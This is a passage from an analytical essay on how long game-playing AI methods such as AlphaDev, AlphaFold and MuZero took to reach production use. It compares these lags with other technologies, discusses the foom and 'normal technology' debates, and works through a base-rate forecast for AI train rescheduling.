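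The sorting code is the exception. Gelmi submitted it to the C++ library on 24 January 2022 in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi 2022), which described it as the product of reinforcement learning. DeepMind needed the approval of the library's maintainers, who asked for changes so that the new code ran only with a few comparators (rules for deciding which of two items comes first) that were known to benefit. After that, Dionne (2022) called the patch "a no-brainer" and accepted it. The code entered the library 74 days after Gelmi submitted it.

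Controlling the place where a system would be deployed doesn't guarantee that the system will be used. Google runs its own data centres, but it is not known to have used AlphaZero's job scheduler there beyond trials. According to Google DeepMind, the existing scheduler relied on hand-written rules that had to suit every workload, so there was room for improvement. The learned scheduler that Google is known to use came from AlphaEvolve instead.

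When a developer controls deployment, production use is also weaker evidence that the product is good. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires than those of Google's engineers across three generations of TPU, but no outside buyer had to compare those layouts with a rival's before Google made the chips. By contrast, the C++ maintainers had benchmarks from three kinds of processor and could have rejected the code.

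Physical trials and regulation explain the unfinished cases best. Of the four systems that control a vehicle or machine, only the balloons reached regular service, whereas eight of the other 13 cases reached production. AlphaFold gives a cleaner comparison because the method and developer are the same for both end points. Biologists had its structures 64 months after the match, but after 129 months no approved drug is publicly known to have come from them. In 2017 a founder of Atomwise, a company that uses AI to look for drugs, told Quartz that there were no shortcuts in which someone "swaps out a Go board" for another application. Atomwise's simulated results became useful only after a laboratory had tested them.

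The balloons fit this explanation worst. They flew in the real stratosphere with poor wind data, yet the learned controller was in regular use within a year and a half of its first reported flight. A bad decision by that controller usually meant a balloon drifting too far from its target, and Google can throw away a poor chip layout before manufacturing anything. A mistake in a tokamak or a clinical trial does far more harm. The amount of harm an error can do may therefore matter more than whether the system is physical. That idea fits the table better than any of the four explanations, but it comes from the same table, so it needs testing on other cases.

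### The most influential case kept the least

AlphaFold, the most influential scientific result in the table, kept none of AlphaGo's search or reinforcement learning. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that the system has users in over 190 countries. They also cite an Innovation Growth Lab analysis, which found that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold probably didn't cause all of that difference, because busy laboratories may have adopted it sooner. ChatGPT, which reached far more people, kept AlphaGo's reinforcement learning but not its search.

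Where the complete game-playing method reached production, it brought small improvements, perhaps because it needs a task that software can run millions of times, and engineers have usually tuned such tasks already. There was no fast, accurate method for determining protein structures, so a good one was worth much more.

A full transfer might rank higher by number of uses, though. AlphaDev also found a hashing routine that was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. Hashing turns a piece of data into a short code so that a computer can find the data quickly. Mankowitz and Michi estimated that computers were running the routine trillions of times a day after its release in a public library in 2023. Each run saves very little time, so this matters in a very different way from showing a biologist the shape of a protein.

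Low fidelity doesn't make a project important either. GNoME scores as low as AlphaFold and has had much less effect so far. Organisational transfer is also such a loose category that it was always likely to include some of the biggest successes. These 17 cases give no reason to expect that keeping more of AlphaGo's method makes a result more valuable, but they are too few to show that it makes a result less valuable.

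### How long other technologies took

Other technologies have mostly taken decades. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) studied 13 of them, including cars, mobile phones and solar panels. It measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years, ranging from 20 for flat-screen televisions to 69 for cars. Ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, and consumer and other end-use products took a median of 27.

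Gross and colleagues found a median of 18 years from prototype to market, and another 18 from market to widespread use. The first stage is the nearest equivalent to the wait between a game result and production use, which was six to eight and a half years across all 17 cases, counting from the Go match. So the game methods reached production use two or three times as fast, even though the 18-year figure is too short because Gross and colleagues deliberately left out technologies that failed.

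Much of that speed came from the product being software. A new sorting routine reached programmers in an update, while a new car needed factories, roads and fuel stations. Hardware can also spread quickly once an obstacle is removed. Efficient gas-fired power stations took only five years to become widespread in Britain after a 15-year moratorium on gas generation ended.

Studies across many countries give similar averages. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found that countries had adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, extended this kind of analysis to 31 technologies and got an average of 41 years. The lags have shrunk over time:

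| Technology | Clock starts | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The last rows make the normal pace for digital technology look faster than it is, for two reasons. The 3G and 4G lags start at the first commercial service, so they leave out all the years of development. The data also end in 2023, so a country that still had no 4G by then couldn't add a long lag to the average.

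The choice of starting date matters just as much for the game programs. Gross and colleagues date solar power from a 1954 silicon cell, although physicists had known the underlying effect since the 1870s. The Go match is a similarly late starting point. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, 16 years before the YouTube announcement. Self-play with a neural network took about 30 years to reach production if we count from TD-Gammon in the early 1990s, which is close to the median for the energy and consumer technologies.

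## What does the record imply for forecasting how capabilities spread?

The 17 cases show that a capability can appear within days and then take years to reach ordinary use. People have drawn opposite lessons from similar histories, partly because some forecast what AI will be able to do and others forecast who will use it and when.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing about whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world combined, a leap they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, he counted it as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*.

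As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to improve gradually because every field would need its own knowledge and specialised parts, built by many companies. One laboratory built AlphaGo Zero from a single network and a simple training loop. It discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and became stronger. In two years, computer Go had gone from never having threatened a professional to playing far better than any human, although no program had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

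He accepted that Go is a closed world where self-play works. He wrote that Hanson could still argue that the real world holds many facts that even a very fast thinker would learn slowly, but that people should state this assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that computer scientists already had plenty of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Software that does many different things is usually a complicated combination of such tools, so finding another one is weak evidence about whether a simple system could do most of the work in an economy. He thought the complexity of the broadest systems would be better evidence.

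The record supports Hanson's view of AlphaGo Zero itself. Its method stayed a specialised tool, and the teams that kept the whole method mostly got small improvements.

By Hanson's own test, though, language models support Yudkowsky's view. They are the broadest AI systems so far, and a single model trained mainly to predict the next token can write code, prove theorems and answer questions about chemistry. Developers add many stages of training and a lot of engineering, but the systems are still much less complex than you would expect from Hanson's argument. He had also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

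Language models got much of their ability from human writing, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark that "our accumulated skills are crap". AlphaFold also needed protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. The leading laboratory usually didn't stay far ahead for long. DeepSeek published a method for building a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released o1, and two mathematicians matched or beat many of AlphaTensor's results within two months. AlphaFold 2 had a much longer lead, but DeepMind made the method public.

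The jump in Go was also less sudden than it looked. Brundage pointed out before the Seoul match that extra processors alone could raise the same AlphaGo design from amateur to professional strength. The largest version used 280 graphics processors, and DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than had worked on earlier Go programs. He argued that anyone judging the pace of progress should first adjust for hardware, data and effort. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero needed only four of Google's chips to play. Training AlphaZero, however, took thousands.

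Neither side's argument settles how fast a capability spreads. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, but 52 months passed before code from an extension of it entered a standard C++ library. Yudkowsky could answer that a system far more capable than people wouldn't have to wait for them to adopt it. The 17 cases can't test that, because people decided where and when to use each system.

### AI as a normal technology

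Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasters pay too much attention to capabilities and too little to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In slides of the same title making the same argument, Narayanan divides this process into four stages. The last column of this table applies them to AlphaFold.

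| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers develop a capability | Benchmarks | Near-experimental accuracy in the 2020 contest |
| Products | Developers build something people can use | Studies of how much it helps | Public code and predictions in 2021 |
| Early adoption | Individuals learn to use it | Surveys | More than three million users by 2026 |
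| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change | Economic statistics | No approved drug publicly known |

A benchmark measures only the methods stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the US bar exam, but the exam rewards knowledge of the law and leaves out much of lawyers' daily work. Games are extremely easy to score, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that easily scored tasks in general tend to be unlike professional work.

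Their second premise is that developers can't perfect many products without putting them to use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. Both improve by trial and error, but AlphaZero could play its next game immediately, while Waymo had to test each version on real roads, and the whole process took about two decades.

Self-play has since reached driving, at least in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a program that learned to drive entirely through self-play, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Its simulator could produce 42 years of driving experience an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the program set records on three benchmarks. These results weaken the claim that cars have to learn on the road, but they still belong to the methods stage. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can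 enable superintelligence* argues that Waymo can learn only so much from simulation, however much it runs, because the simulated world doesn't quite match the real one.

Critics have most directly attacked the essay's view of adoption. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't put AI in the same category as past technologies. *Lab vs. Life* adds that adoption could be faster because AI might adapt itself to a job instead of forcing a company to reorganise, and because firms that adopt it quickly might drive cautious ones out of business.

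The game record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between stages more than their timescale. Capability and use clearly moved at different speeds, but nine of the 17 systems reached production within eight and a half years of the Go match, and chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that production is only the second of their stages. They also say in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, and the 17 cases don't show how long adoption would take then.

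### How fast people are taking up AI

By the simplest measure, the share of people using it, AI has spread extremely fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that a larger share of working-age Americans use AI than used the internet or personal computers at a similar time after each technology's first mass-market product. Anthropic (2025) estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history.

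Narayanan and Kapoor object that these comparisons mostly count who has tried a tool. Personal computers were expensive, whereas anyone with an internet connection could open ChatGPT. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users ran one on any given day.

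That last figure then rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A developer can therefore sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption overnight, even if users' habits change slowly, but only if the obstacle is inside a product it controls.

More recent surveys show widespread but often light use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or at home by May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users used it weekly, but only about a quarter used it daily. Two surveys show use at work still rising towards half of workers, while another shows a decline. In a separate survey of executives in seven countries, only a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years.

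Averages also hide large differences between places and jobs:

- Across 35 European countries in 2024, the share of workers using generative AI ranged from under 3% to about a quarter. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that the best predictor was how many people in a country worked at a computer almost all the time.
- In South Korea, 52% of workers used it for their jobs, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), but far fewer did so in service, sales and manual work.
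- In the United States, reported use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Companies and workers with access to the same model can use it differently. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, found that firms adopted it at different times and that some workers used it more than others. Firms still had to discover where it was useful and fit it into their existing work. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether "adoption" means trying the tool, using it every day or changing how a company works.

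### Has deep reinforcement learning produced economic value?

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, has produced measurable value outside games, but little of it came from the systems closest to the game programs. The savings from MuZero on YouTube and from AlphaDev's sorting code were small, and neither has a public monetary estimate.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to look for AI-written code in millions of contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and estimated from the results that generative AI saved the United States $9.6 to $14.4 billion in programming costs in 2024. By then, developers routinely trained language models with reinforcement learning, so it is no longer reasonable to say the technique has led to nothing of economic value.

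We don't know how much of those savings came from reinforcement learning. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from predicting text, and some programmers might have saved time with a model that had no further training. Contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which suggests that the additional training matters a lot, but we can't convert that preference into dollars.

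The effect on whole economies is harder to see. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found smaller effects in national surveys and official records than in experiments, probably because organisations adjust slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but early and mixed evidence for the economy as a whole.

### Do general-purpose models end the old lag?

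The earlier teams often spent years turning one problem into something like a game, then trained a new network for it. A company with a capable language model can try it in a new field by describing the task and, where possible, supplying a program that scores the answers. If this works well enough, forecasters shouldn't expect future applications to take as long as the earlier ones did.

The record gives this argument a good deal of support. Most of the delay in the 17 cases came before anyone had publicly shown that the method worked on the problem, and that is the part a general-purpose model could shorten most. AlphaEvolve has already worked on problems as different as circuits and delivery routes.

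Its users still had to decide what to score, which took some experts months. *Where is the world rich in feedback?* describes programming as unusually favourable because compilers and test suites can check what a model writes. Much of medicine, management and law has nothing comparable. The company Epic built a prediction tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual hospitals.

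The share of development time that a general-purpose model saves also depends on how long the work after the research takes. Suppose a scheduling program and a drug each need 5 years of research, after which the program takes 1 year to put into use and the drug takes 10 years of design and trials. If a general-purpose model cuts the research to 6 months, the program arrives after 1.5 years instead of 6, and the drug after 10.5 years instead of 15. Better models might also make drugs more likely to pass their trials, but patients still have to take them for long enough to show whether they work.

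Sometimes a job lasts for reasons that can't be found by listing what AI can and can't do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that radiology is projected to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be due to any known ability that radiologists have and AI lacks. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

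The argument for general-purpose models is therefore strongest in software and weakest where trials, equipment or regulators limit how fast a technology can be adopted. New firms may replace slow ones, as *Lab vs. Life* suggests, but a new drug company still has to run clinical trials and a new railway operator has to satisfy the safety regulator.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI company beats every existing method on a simulated benchmark for rescheduling trains after a breakdown. Will at least one national railway use the method in everyday operations within five years?

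AI researchers have an uneven record of forecasting when AI will reach particular milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by Scott Alexander, examines two surveys that asked them about 32 milestones. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached as many milestones earlier than their median forecasts as it had missed or reached late. The 2022 group estimated that five of the milestones were four to ten years away, but judges later decided that ChatGPT had reached all five within three months. Between the surveys, the typical forecast date became three years later, as though many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than predicting a date.

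A set of past cases gives a steadier starting point. Of the 17 cases, five reached production within five years of the game program they started from: chemical synthesis planning (just within the limit, on an approximate date), the balloons, AlphaChip, YouTube compression and the sorting code. The raw share is 5/17, or 29%. For a small sample, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession instead:

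chance = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of successes and n the number of cases. The rule follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before seeing any cases. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so three successes out of three give 80% instead of certainty. Here it gives 6/19, or 32%. With so few cases, a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 50% would be plausible.

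Forecasters can usually beat this rule, but by less on questions about AI. Alexander cites an analysis in which users of the forecasting site Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on an accuracy score across all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions.

The next step is to adjust for the railway. This is easiest with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 32% chance has odds of 6/13, or 0.46.

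- **Simulator.** The company has a good one, but good simulators didn't bring earlier results in the 17 cases. The odds stay as they are.
- **Objective.** A program can add up minutes of delay, but a railway also cares about crowding, crews and missed connections. A small increase seems fair, so multiply by 1.2. This number is a judgement.
- **Control of deployment.** The company doesn't run any trains. Developers could put about nine of the 17 systems into use themselves, and six of those reached production, against three of the other eight. Laplace's rule turns three out of eight into 40%, or odds of 0.67, while the odds for all 17 are 1.11. Dividing one by the other gives a multiplier of 0.6.

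The adjusted odds are 0.46 × 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.33, or a 25% chance. Deciding which cases count as having control of deployment is partly subjective. For example, AlphaTensor could go in either group because Google could use its methods on its own chips.

The choice of past cases matters much more than these adjustments. The following table applies the same multipliers to six reference classes.

| Past cases | In production within five years | Starting estimate | Adjusted for the railway |
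|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, counted from the Go match | 3 of 17 | 21% | 16% |
| Seven uses that DeepMind named for AlphaGo Zero or MuZero before they reached production | 1 of 7 | 22% | 17% |
| The 17 plus the eight other famous game programs, with Watson as the only added success | 6 of 25 | 26% | 20% |
| All 17, counted from each one's own game program | 5 of 17 | 32% | 25% |
| Cases with a first result at least five years old, plus the 1990s studies of lifts, shuttle cargo and phone channels | 5 of 9 | 55% | 46% |
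| The same cases without the 1990s studies | 5 of 6 | 75% | 68% |

The estimates run from 16% to 68% even though the company, the railway and the multipliers are the same in every row. Most of the difference comes from the point at which each estimate starts. The lower two rows start from a result on the real problem, by which time many unsuccessful ideas have already dropped out.

The seven uses named in advance are especially relevant because a forecaster also has to name the industry before knowing the outcome. The 17 cases were easier to find because something had worked in each. On the other hand, the benchmark is already about trains, so the company is further along than a team that has only won at Go. An estimate of 20 to 30% seems reasonable for now.

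A successful trial on real trains would justify raising the estimate towards those in the lower rows, perhaps to about 50%. A working general-purpose model that other railways could test cheaply would also justify a higher estimate. The estimate that most national railways would use the method within five years should be well below 20%, because many operators and regulators would each have to approve it.
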